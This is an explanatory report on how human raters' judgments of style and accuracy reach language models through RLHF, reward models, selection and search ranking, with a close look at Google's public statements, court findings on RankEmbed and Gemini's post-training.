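# How Human Ratings of Style and Accuracy Affect the Factual Precision of Language Models

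## How a rating can reach a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The companies that build these models pay people, called raters, to judge the models' answers against written instructions. Under these instructions, raters often judge accuracy, which is whether the claims in an answer are true. They often also judge style and format, which cover whatever can change while the claims stay the same, such as tone, length, lists and bold type.

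Paying people to look for errors may make a model more accurate, but their ratings have no effect on the model until somebody uses them. Companies can use ratings in several ways, some of which change a model much more directly than others. Raters also often give an answer a single rating that covers many properties, including whether it is true.

### What raters produce

Many raters work for outside firms. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Lambert (2026), who has trained many openly released models, the company buying the judgments first agrees on detailed instructions with the vendor. The vendor then delivers the judgments in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the raters are mostly crowd-workers or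 volunteers who know little about the research, so research teams have to stay in touch with them to keep their judgments in line with what the researchers want.

The simplest product is a score. On Lambert's sample scale, a 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. A 3 on a scale like this could mean that the rater found a mistake or found the answer dull, and the number doesn't show which.

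More often, raters see two answers to the same question side by side and say which is better, sometimes on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. A collection of these choices is called preference data. The winning answer need not be correct, as Lambert points out, because both answers may be wrong.

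Raters can also label errors one at a time. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check each claim in biographies written by language models against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. Finally, a rater can write a better answer or repair a bad one, which gives the developer a text for the model to imitate.

Jiang and colleagues observe that comparisons come naturally to people but carry little information, while absolute judgments carry more and are harder to collect. The formats also differ in reliability. When two of the freelancers in the *FActScore* study checked the same claims, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which system had written the biography. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on collecting comparisons from ordinary users, describes preference data as "often noisy and inconsistent". People probably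 agree more easily on whether Wikipedia supports a birth date than on which of two essays is better.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Human ratings are used late in a model's training, after pre-training. During pre-training, the model reads an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to give a high probability to each next word given the words before it. It learns to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones, and Jiang and colleagues name factually incorrect web content as one source of bad output later on.

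A model fresh from pre-training continues text and does not really answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, completes the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but the further training changed the text around it.

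Post-training is all training after pre-training, and it has three main parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to questions. In preference tuning, it moves toward answers that people prefer. Lambert describes this part as "largely about style" and about preferences that are hard to put into numbers. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones.

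Human raters are needed because automatic checking doesn't work for every task. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, note that many realistic language tasks are hard to check reliably with a program, and they see this as a reason for the growing reliance on human feedback. There is no answer key that a simple program can use to check a biography or an account of a historical dispute.

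### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way of training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern. After instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, Lambert explains, it went like this:

1. Collect choices. The model writes several answers to each prompt and raters rank them. OpenAI used four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. About 33,000 prompts went into this stage.
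2. Fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for an answer. Training adjusts it until it tends to give the answer that raters chose a higher number than the answer they rejected.
3. Train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable.

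In the third step no rater reads anything. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it is an imperfect stand-in, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity that training maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. With a large β the model stays close to where it began. With a small β it is free to chase reward, including reward that the reward model hands out for bad reasons.

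Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference. This works because the best solution to the RLHF problem has a known mathematical form, which allows the reward to be expressed through the language model's own probabilities.

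### What a preference does to accuracy

To get from choices to numbers, reward models typically use the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and says that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

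Suppose, for illustration, that good formatting adds 1.0 to an answer's score and having no errors adds 0.5. A well-formatted answer with an error then scores 1.0, and a plain, correct answer scores 0.5. The well-formatted answer wins with probability σ(0.5), about 62%.

The raters in this example do care about truth, since they pick the correct answer 62% of the time when two answers have the same formatting. But they give formatting twice as much weight, and the reward model learns the same weighting.

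Training can then exaggerate the raters' mild preference. In the ideal solution to the RLHF problem, a model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the model can give only these two answers and starts out equally likely to give either. With β at 1, it gives the well-formatted wrong answer 62% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. With β at 0.5, it does so 73% of the time, and with β at 0.1, over 99%.

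Raters' preference for formatting does not by itself make a model less accurate. If the model can choose from all four combinations (formatted or plain, correct or wrong), and they are equally likely at the start, the same formula pushes it toward formatting and toward correctness separately. Its share of correct answers is then the same as if raters ignored formatting. The bonus for formatting does harm only when the available formatted answers are wrong more often than the plain ones, or when the model has no correct answer to give and can still get the bonus.

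Length is a plausible case of the first kind. Min and colleagues found that the later part of a generated biography had significantly worse accuracy than the earlier part, in every system they tested by hand. If raters like long answers, and models make answers longer by adding claims, then the extra claims will tend to come from the worse end. (Padding the same claims with more words would do no such harm.)

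The formula also simplifies how people choose by reducing everything a rater cares about to one number. Kim and colleagues question a different assumption, that a preference reflects how good each answer is on its own. They argue that people often compare an answer with what the system could have done instead, and their training method treats a preference as a judgment about how far each answer falls short. If they are right, the usual reading of preference data is inaccurate in ways that better raters would not fix.

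### Four routes from rating to behavior

RLHF is only one way for a rating to affect what a model says. There are four worth keeping apart:

1. The rating is a training label for the language model. Instruction tuning on answers that raters wrote or approved works this way, and so does DPO. The link is short: change the label and the next round of training changes the model's parameters.
2. The rating trains a reward model or an automated judge, which then trains the language model. An automated judge is a language model that rates answers in place of a person.
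3. The rating decides which model the company releases, or which training recipe or dataset it keeps. This is selection, and no model trains on the rating.
4. The rating trains a search system, and the language model reads the search results before it answers.

Much of the appeal of reward models and automated judges is their low cost. A single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while Lambert puts the price of a judgment from a strong language model at under a cent. A reward model likewise lets a developer use a limited number of human choices to score any number of new answers. The raters' errors carry over to those scores, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research that has found biases in reward models. A bias toward style matters most for accuracy. Reward models can also influence the training labels. In rejection sampling,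 the language model writes many answers, the reward model picks the best, and the language model is then trained to imitate them.

Ratings can also affect a model through selection, which is easier to overlook. Developers routinely train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on an evaluation. When raters supply the evaluation, their preferences determine which version is kept, even if no rating was used to adjust the model's parameters. Google says that its raters' scores do not directly change its algorithms or models and only help to measure how well its systems work, but such measurements could still be used to choose between versions.

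The search route requires a model that bases its answers on retrieved documents, a practice known as grounding. If training on ratings changes how the search system ranks pages, the language model will receive different pages and may make different claims, even though its own parameters haven't changed. The size of this effect depends on how closely the model follows the retrieved text. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, a product that combined a search engine with a language model, often copied search results directly into its answers even when they were largely irrelevant to the question.

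Many chat products show the user two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that some developers train on these ratings, while others only use them to compare models. An outsider usually can't tell which route a rating takes, because the screen looks the same in both cases.

### What it means for a model to be accurate

Factual precision is the share of the factual claims in an answer that are true. If an answer makes 20 claims and 18 are true, its precision is 18/20, or 0.90. Factual recall is the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. If a full answer would need 40 facts and this one includes 18, its recall is 0.45. Raising one can lower the other. An answer to the same question with five claims, all true, has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.125.

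The best-known way to measure precision in long answers is FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues. It breaks an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen source. An answer's score is the fraction of its facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over its answers. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

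The original study had three systems write biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, so the scores are little guide to current models, but the method is still in use. The study also introduced an automated version that uses a language model to do the checking and has an error rate under 2%. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the measure.

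FActScore suits the question of style and accuracy because it ignores presentation. The same claims get the same score whether they appear in a numbered list or a paragraph. But it counts every fact equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. It also measures whether a source supports a claim, which is close to measuring whether the claim is true but not the same. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, they found that the human checkers had made mistakes on three, and that in one case Wikipedia itself was inconsistent and wrong.

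A model can also score higher by declining to answer. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. If refusals counted as zeros, ChatGPT's score would drop from 58.3% to 50.0%. Its precision also fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so a version that refused to write about obscure people would have scored much better without getting any more facts right. Any claim that training has raised precision therefore needs to include how often the model still answers and how much it writes.

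Calibration is separate from factual precision. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. It can be well calibrated and still have poor factual precision if it guesses often and marks its guesses as uncertain. Ratings could make one property worse without affecting the other. Suppose raters dislike hedging, and training removes "probably" from every answer without changing the underlying claims. A claim-by-claim check that ignores hedges would give the model the same score as before, but readers would lose their only warning that a claim was uncertain.

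## What Google says its raters do

In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rules for some of the people who rate answers from its chatbot, Gemini. Google responded that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, and it has since said the same about its models.

### The rule about skipping

The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarizes the TechCrunch report, the old guidelines told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. The new guidelines told them instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and rating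 it required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". The objection is good if someone better was available. A skipped question about drug interactions might reach a pharmacist, but it might also reach another generalist who skips it too, leaving Google with no rating. Under the new rule, Google gets a rating either way, but more ratings come from people who can't tell whether the answer is right.

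Google replied to Engadget shortly after the article appeared. It said that raters do many kinds of tasks across its products and give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as on content. It also said that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems are working. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) attributes a slightly different version of the reply, with the same sentence about algorithms, to Shira McNamara, a Google spokesperson.

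A spokesperson also argued that the new rule would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only supposed to judge the parts they understood. For example, a rater who can't follow a proof can still notice broken formatting.

The strength of this argument depends on whether raters score formatting and accuracy separately. If they do, a non-expert can rate the formatting and leave accuracy blank without making the accuracy scores less reliable. If they give only one overall score, a non-expert's score mostly reflects presentation, and it goes into the same average as an expert's. Google could use the notes to separate experts from non-experts, but the company didn't say in its statement whether it does.

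Raters for Bard, the Google chatbot that became Gemini, often gave answers a single overall score on a scale from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful", according to Business Insider's *Google's ChatGPT rival is trained by workers who are under pressure* (2023).

### Where the wording comes from

Google had been saying much the same thing about web search for years. In a post on changes to its search engine, Google (2019) wrote that rater data "is not used directly in our ranking algorithms" and compared it to the feedback cards that diners leave in a restaurant. A year later Danny Sullivan, the company's public liaison for Search, wrote most of what would become the Gemini statement. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes ratings as "a data point that, when taken in aggregate," helps Google measure how well its systems are working.

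In 2020 the claim was mainly that a rater's score for a page doesn't change where that page ranks. Sullivan sensibly explained that Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages that keep changing, so people could never score them all. Raters instead compare two sets of results for the same sample of queries, one from the current search engine and one from a version with a change Google is considering. In 2019, Google ran 62,937 of these side-by-side experiments and more than 383,000 other search quality tests, which helped it make over 3,600 changes to its search algorithms.

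Google repeated the claim about Search in later years. Tucker (2023), a member of the Search quality team, wrote that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". On a help page, Google says raters also categorize information "to improve our systems", for example by recording what language a page is in. Labels like these are commonly used to train models, though Google doesn't say on that page that it trains on them.

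Google was applying the claim to chatbots by July 2023, when Bloomberg reported on the people rating Bard. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quotes the company as saying that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and are "by no means the only way we promote accuracy". But Google also said that raters use a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". If both statements are true, ratings must improve the models through some intermediate step, which Google didn't describe.

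Google gave the broadest version of this statement in September 2025, in reply to a Guardian article. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that ratings help to measure Google's systems "but do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The added words "or models" matter because a reader could have taken "algorithms" in the 2024 statement to mean only search ranking.

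Sullivan's reason for not ranking pages by raters' scores doesn't apply to this broader claim. People can't score every page or chatbot answer, but a model trained on a sample of their scores can. A US court has found that Google does something like this in Search. According to a passage quoted by Hobo Web, a search-marketing site, the training data for a ranking model called RankEmbed includes raters' scores of web pages.

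Google may once have flatly denied using rater data for machine learning. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, reports that someone asked Sullivan about this in 2018 and that he answered "We don't use it that way" in a tweet that has since disappeared. This is weak evidence because it relies on one person's record of a deleted message.

### What raters say about the work

Raters' own accounts come mostly from interviews with reporters and from a union campaign. They describe what the work can be like but don't measure how often ratings are wrong.

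In July 2023, six contract workers told Bloomberg that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the past year. Bloomberg reported that they assessed answers on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws without having specific expertise. One worker, Ed Stackhouse, had warned Congress in a letter that May that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone and presentation instead. It also disputed the workers' claim that an automated system flagged them for taking too long.

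The documents that workers gave Bloomberg are better evidence than the interviews. They show deadlines as short as three minutes. One example in the instructions concerns evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Raters were supposed to check for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and under the guidelines they "do not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In another example, an answer about Michael Jackson dates the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines treat the error as minor. That is reasonable for judging helpfulness, but FActScore would count the wrong year as a full error, so an answer can do well under Google's instructions and still lose factual precision.

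Raters of search results had similar complaints when Google moved them to rating chatbot answers in 2023. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* quotes one who described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task."

The Guardian's article of September 2025 reports similar complaints. Tangermann relays one rater's account of feeling pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and of imagining a patient "googling what I'm editing". Raters without special expertise also described checking answers about architecture and astrophysics. Another rater, who worked for GlobalLogic, said that the raters had no idea where their work was going or how Google used it. So although raters can describe their deadlines and instructions from experience, they are often guessing when they say that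 they are training the model.

A survey gives some idea of how common the complaints are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, at Google's contractors and elsewhere. Of those who received an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These are workers' opinions, collected by organizations that campaign on their behalf. A rushed rater may still pick the right answer, and a company can throw out ratings that look careless.

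### What "directly" rules out

Google's statement has several possible meanings, and they exclude different routes from a rating to a model's behavior.

| What "not directly" could mean | Routes ruled out | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| No single rating decides what happens to the page or answer that the rater saw | None | All four |
| No system looks up the ratings while it is answering a user | None | All four |
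| Google doesn't train the language model on the ratings themselves | Training labels | Reward models and automated judges; selection; search |
| Google doesn't train any model on the ratings | Training labels; reward models and automated judges; search | Selection |

The top row gives the meaning that Sullivan explained in 2020, and in that sense the claim is almost certainly true. It is also true of ordinary RLHF, where one comparison among tens of thousands has very little effect and no rating is needed after training. So Google could use its raters exactly as OpenAI used the raters for InstructGPT and still say, in this sense, that no rating directly affects the model.

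Many readers will probably take the 2025 statement to mean that Google trains no model on ratings. Google could have said that more simply without the word "directly", but it had used the word about Search for years and may have just copied it. The finding about RankEmbed is stronger evidence against this reading, at least for ratings of search results.

Even if Google trains nothing on ratings, it could still use them to choose between versions of a system, because companies measure their systems partly to decide what to do with them. In a 2020 video about Search, Google explained that it looks at all the ratings together "to see which version of Google consistently delivered the highest quality" results, according to the transcript in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*. Google has since described a similar process for the AI-written answers in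 Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* reports that evaluators check samples of these answers and the pages they link to before Google widely releases any significant change to the underlying models. Google would have little reason to pay for these checks if the results could never delay or change a release. Ratings used this way affect the model through somebody's decision, so Google can fairly call their effect indirect.

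The statement also covers only ratings, but the same workforce does other work. Alba reports that workers at Accenture wrote answers to prompts for Bard, including poems in the style of Shakespeare. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that Ricardo Levario, who joined GlobalLogic in 2023, often rewrote AI answers or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. His union's complaint to the US labor board describes around 1,800 GlobalLogic employees who do "rating, labeling and training" for Google's AI products (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Google could use all of this writing for instruction tuning without contradicting its statements about ratings.

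### The case for Google's position

Google's position is easier to defend as a claim about accuracy than as a claim about how ratings reach its models. One bad score has almost no effect on an average of thousands. If raters make mistakes independently, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so an average of 100 ratings has about a tenth of the error of a single rating. Google also has ways of checking accuracy that don't rely on hurried generalists.

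Google's own research partly supports the argument about averages. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study in which researchers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated raters comparing a better model with a worse one. About 1,000 ratings were often enough to tell the models apart reliably if the researchers divided them well between test examples and raters. The usual three to five raters per example were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. The simulation used datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness, so its results may not apply to factual errors.

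Averaging can't remove mistakes that raters share. Suppose raters compare a plain, correct answer about a drug dose with a well-formatted wrong one. Experts pick the correct answer 90% of the time. Non-experts mostly go by the formatting and pick it 30% of the time. If half the raters are experts, the correct answer gets 60% of the votes and wins. If only a fifth are experts, it gets 42% and loses, and collecting more votes from the same mix would only make that result more certain. The new skipping rule carries this risk if raters give one overall score, but not if Google uses the notes to exclude non-experts from any judgment about accuracy.

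The argument from other checks is stronger. When Google defended the new rule in 2024, it pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers are accurate with respect to supplied documents. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google also runs automated checks, before and after each model update, on whether sources support the individual claims in Search's AI answers. Such checks can catch a wrong dose that a rater missed in three minutes, but they can fail too. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to Google's own guidance, automated judges can favor long or well-formatted answers and miss incorrect ones. Google's statements about its raters also don't cover an important case, in which a new version pleases raters more but does worse on the accuracy checks.

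## What court records and Google's technical documents show

Some of the best evidence about how Google uses ratings comes from an antitrust case. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. To decide on remedies, the court examined the data behind Google's ranking systems, which include scores from human raters. It issued its findings on September 2, 2025 (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). That month, Google told the press that ratings do not directly affect its "algorithms or models".

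### Rater scores in Search

Google ranks web pages with several systems that learn from different data. One of them, Navboost, is essentially a large table of what users searched for and clicked on over 13 months. Another, RankEmbed, is a neural network. The court found that RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on a portion of 70 days of search logs (the public version of the opinion omits the percentage) and on scores that human raters gave to web pages.

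The court says Google uses these scores "to measure the quality of organic search results", meaning the unpaid results. Google publicly describes ratings as a way to measure Search, but it also uses these scores to train part of it. The court based this finding largely on testimony from Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president of Search.

The court doesn't explain how RankEmbed learns from a score, but models of this kind usually work like this:

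1. The model turns a query and a page into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates how well they match.
2. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that pages with high scores match their queries better and pages with low scores match them worse.
3. The trained model then calculates matches for new queries and for pages that no rater has ever seen.

Suppose a rater gives a high score to a hospital's page about the right dose of lisinopril. Training on that score slightly changes the model's parameters, which apply to every search, so Google doesn't need to look up the score when someone searches for the drug. The change might help a pharmacist's page about a different drug outrank a forum post. The hospital's page may barely move, because its score is one example among many and other systems also affect the ranking.

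Google uses ratings to train a model that ranks pages, so ratings do affect ranking. Google can still truthfully say that a rating doesn't determine where the rated page appears.

Since 2022, Google has told its search raters in their instructions that ratings also help improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results. This suggests that a ranking model may learn from the examples, although it could also mean that engineers read them.

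RankEmbed seems important to Search. According to the court, Google trained it on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models, yet it gives better results. Nayak testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong impact, especially on "long-tail" queries, which few people make. Click records are less useful for these queries because they get fewer clicks.

None of this shows how much the raters contributed, since the model also learned from search logs. The parties had little reason to find out at trial, because the plaintiffs wanted Google to share the user data that its monopoly had helped it collect. They conceded that Google could keep the raters' scores, and the court ordered it to share only the clicks and queries used to train RankEmbed.

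The scores also depend partly on how conveniently a page answers the searcher's question, and a rater may miss an error in the page. Training on such scores could make Search more useful without making the top pages much more accurate.

### From search results to Gemini's answers

RankEmbed also affects which web pages Gemini receives. Google grounds its Gemini models using FastSearch, a system the court found to be based on RankEmbed's signals. FastSearch returns a short, ranked set of web results faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but the results are of lower quality than Search's full rankings. Google has built FastSearch into Vertex AI, a cloud service that also supplies the Gemini app with web results.

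The court found that grounding reduces invented facts and makes answers more factual. A language model answers questions about common facts reasonably well but has more trouble with obscure ones, and its training data doesn't cover events after a cutoff date. A relevant web page can supply the missing information.

These findings suggest that raters could make Gemini more accurate by scoring web pages. Their scores help train RankEmbed, whose signals help FastSearch choose the pages Gemini bases its answers on.

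This chain is an inference, because the court made the findings separately and never concluded that raters' scores make Gemini more accurate. The scores were also for web pages, whereas the GlobalLogic workers rated chatbot answers. No one has published a measurement of the effect.

The last step is the hardest to establish. Grounding can improve answers on average even if the raters' scores don't improve the choice of pages. However, some testimony indicates that search quality matters. A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answers. OpenAI built its own search index after quality problems with outside search providers.

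Other evidence suggests that the effect may be small. The plaintiffs' computer science expert would say only that better grounded answers from a better search index were a "logical implication" of his opinion. The court also found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factuality, even though Google had far more search data than its rivals. This comparison is weak evidence because the chatbots differ in many ways besides search.

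Google has measured how much search and other tools can improve a model's accuracy, but not how much raters' scores add. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, compares an early version of Gemini Pro with the same model after training to use tools. With tools, the model scored 70.8% on Realtime QA, a test about current events, up from 39.2%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it scored 68.0%, up from 59.0%. Raters' scores could account for only part of any gain from search.

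Suppose, for illustration, that training on raters' scores raises the share of questions for which FastSearch finds a correct page from 80% to 84%. If Gemini uses search for half of all questions and follows the page 90% of the time, it will answer another 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8% of questions correctly. If raters instead favored attractive pages with errors, Gemini could answer fewer questions correctly.

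The calculation may be too simple for newer models. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.0 was the company's first model family trained to call tools such as Google Search natively, and Gemini 2.5 can search again to verify its answer. A model that searches often depends more on how Google ranks pages, but it is also less likely to repeat an error from one page if it compares several. It is therefore unclear whether ranking now matters more or less.

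People also affect Gemini's sources in ways that don't involve ratings. The Gemini app can use parts of Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things. The court found that thousands of employees and contractors help Google process the data that goes into it. If they correct a shop's opening hours or a politician's date of birth, Gemini may give the correct fact without further training.

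### Gemini's training at the trial

The plaintiffs also asked for the user data that Google uses to train Gemini. The court refused and said there was only "sparse" evidence that Google trains Gemini models on users' interactions with Search. Google doesn't use clicks and queries in Gemini's pre-training. It considered doing so but decided the benefit was too small to justify it.

The evidence about post-training was less clear. Google uses a model called MAGIT to help fine-tune Gemini to write AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Search, in the desired format. Google trains MAGIT on "Search data", but the plaintiffs never explained what kind of data this was, how much of it Google used or whether it mattered. The data might include raters' scores or consist only of queries and results.

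The court's remark about sparse evidence applies to data from users. The plaintiffs weren't trying to prove that paid raters influence Gemini, so the remark doesn't show that those raters have little influence.

The opinion contains one hint about human judgments in pre-training. In its findings, the court cites a slide, discussed by a witness, that lists "human evaluation data" among the data that Google and its competitors use to pre-train their models. Developers usually introduce human judgments later, in post-training. The court doesn't say what "human evaluation data" covers, and it could mean ratings of chatbot answers or something as ordinary as documents that people have sorted by quality.

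### How ratings trained the first Gemini models

Google's technical reports are much clearer about post-training. Google writes that it first trained the original Gemini models to imitate good answers. Experts wrote some of these answers, and a model generated others, which people sometimes revised or reviewed. Raters then compared answers to the same prompt and gave feedback on individual ones. Google trained reward models on this feedback and used them for RLHF.

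The raters gave feedback on factuality as well as creativity and safety, so their judgments about truth helped train the models. As the language model improved, its answers tested the limits of the reward model, so Google repeatedly collected more feedback to improve the reward model.

Google found that the value of the feedback depended heavily on which prompts it chose and how it generated the candidate answers. For example, if both answers give the same wrong date, a rater's choice between them can't teach the model the right date, however carefully the rater checks. The choice will probably reflect some other difference, such as style.

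In one case, Google used ratings more directly, to select training examples. To train Gemini in other languages, it automatically translated English prompts and answers and had at least three raters judge each translation. It kept a translation only if most of them called it accurate.

Google has used human ratings of Gemini's answers to evaluate models as well as to train them. Raters compared answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each one, and Google built automated judges to imitate the raters' preferences and guide development.

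### The weights in the reward model

Google has given one unusually specific detail about accuracy in Gemini's reward model. In 2023, it said that it had trained a "multi-headed" reward model using a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. A multi-headed model reads an answer once and produces several numbers, where an ordinary reward model produces one. In the simplest version, the total reward is

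R = w_h r_h + w_f r_f + w_s r_s,

where each r is a score for helpfulness, factuality or safety, and each w is the weight that the developer gives to that score.

Separate scores can reduce the problem of a single overall rating, because a developer who finds too many errors can raise the weight on factuality without collecting every rating again.

The weights can then determine whether a model is trained to favor correct answers. Suppose a plain, correct answer scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for factuality, while a polished, wrong answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for factuality. Both are equally safe, so safety can be left out of the totals. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.5 and factuality 0.3, the correct answer scores higher, at 0.50 to 0.45. With the same ratings but weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher, at 0.54 to 0.44.

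Good weights aren't enough if the factuality score is unreliable. Suppose the polished answer misleads the raters who check facts, and the reward model learns to give answers like it 0.5 for factuality. With the first set of weights, the wrong answer now scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50. If Google raised the weight on factuality further, it would also be rewarding the style that misled the raters.

Google hasn't published the weights it used or said which category covers style and format, though helpfulness seems most likely. It described the multi-headed model in only one sentence. Google discusses reward models in its fuller account of how it post-trained the same models but doesn't mention separate heads, so current Gemini models may use a different design.

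### The factuality experiment

Google also tested whether training aimed at factuality made Gemini more accurate. It compared a version of Gemini Pro that had no such training with the version it had after the final stage of post-training. The factuality training combined examples chosen for the purpose with RLHF. Google reports results on three tests:

| What the test measured | Without factuality training | After final post-training |
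|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers to requests for facts | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Attribution of answers to a supplied text | 40.2% | 60.0% |
| Correct hedging on unanswerable prompts | 0% | 69.3% |

People fact-checked every answer in the first test by hand and checked the answers in the second against the supplied text. An automated system scored the third test. An unanswerable prompt might be a question about the cause of an event that never happened, and the model should point out the false premise instead of inventing a cause.

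The drop in inaccurate answers is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals, 5.8% to 7.8% before the training and 3.1% to 4.8% after, do not overlap. Google says the training halved the error rate, but the drop in these figures is about 43%. Google had earlier published a larger drop, from 7.9% to 3.4%.

This is the strongest evidence in Google's documents that human feedback can help make Gemini more accurate, but it doesn't show how much ratings contributed. Google used both chosen examples and RLHF and didn't report separate results for each, so excellent human-written examples alone could have produced the results in the table.

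The first test also counts inaccurate answers rather than inaccurate claims, so it doesn't measure factual precision. An answer with one error may count the same as an answer with ten. Greater caution could also explain part of the improvement. If the original model gave 67 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, and training taught it to decline 29 of those questions, its error rate would fall from 6.7% to 3.8% without any more correct answers. Google didn't report how often the models declined to answer in this test, but in the third test, training made the model hedge far more on unanswerable prompts.

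Finally, Google designed this training specifically to improve factuality, so the result doesn't show what happens when raters judge mainly style or give one score for overall quality.

### Human preference data in newer models

Google still trains Gemini on human preferences, according to its more recent documents, which list "human preference" data in the post-training dataset for Gemini 2.5 and describe a reward modeling stage. Google also says it has put more computing power into reinforcement learning, with a focus on two other kinds of reward, verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards". The second kind appears to come from automated judges.

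Human ratings may therefore make up a smaller share of the training signal than they did in 2023. But they could still affect training indirectly if Google trains its automated judges on human preferences or tunes them to agree with raters.

Google still treats human preferences as an important sign of success. Its account of Gemini 2.5's post-training highlights gains on LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means voters would prefer the newer model about 67% of the time. They might prefer it for its accuracy, its style or both.

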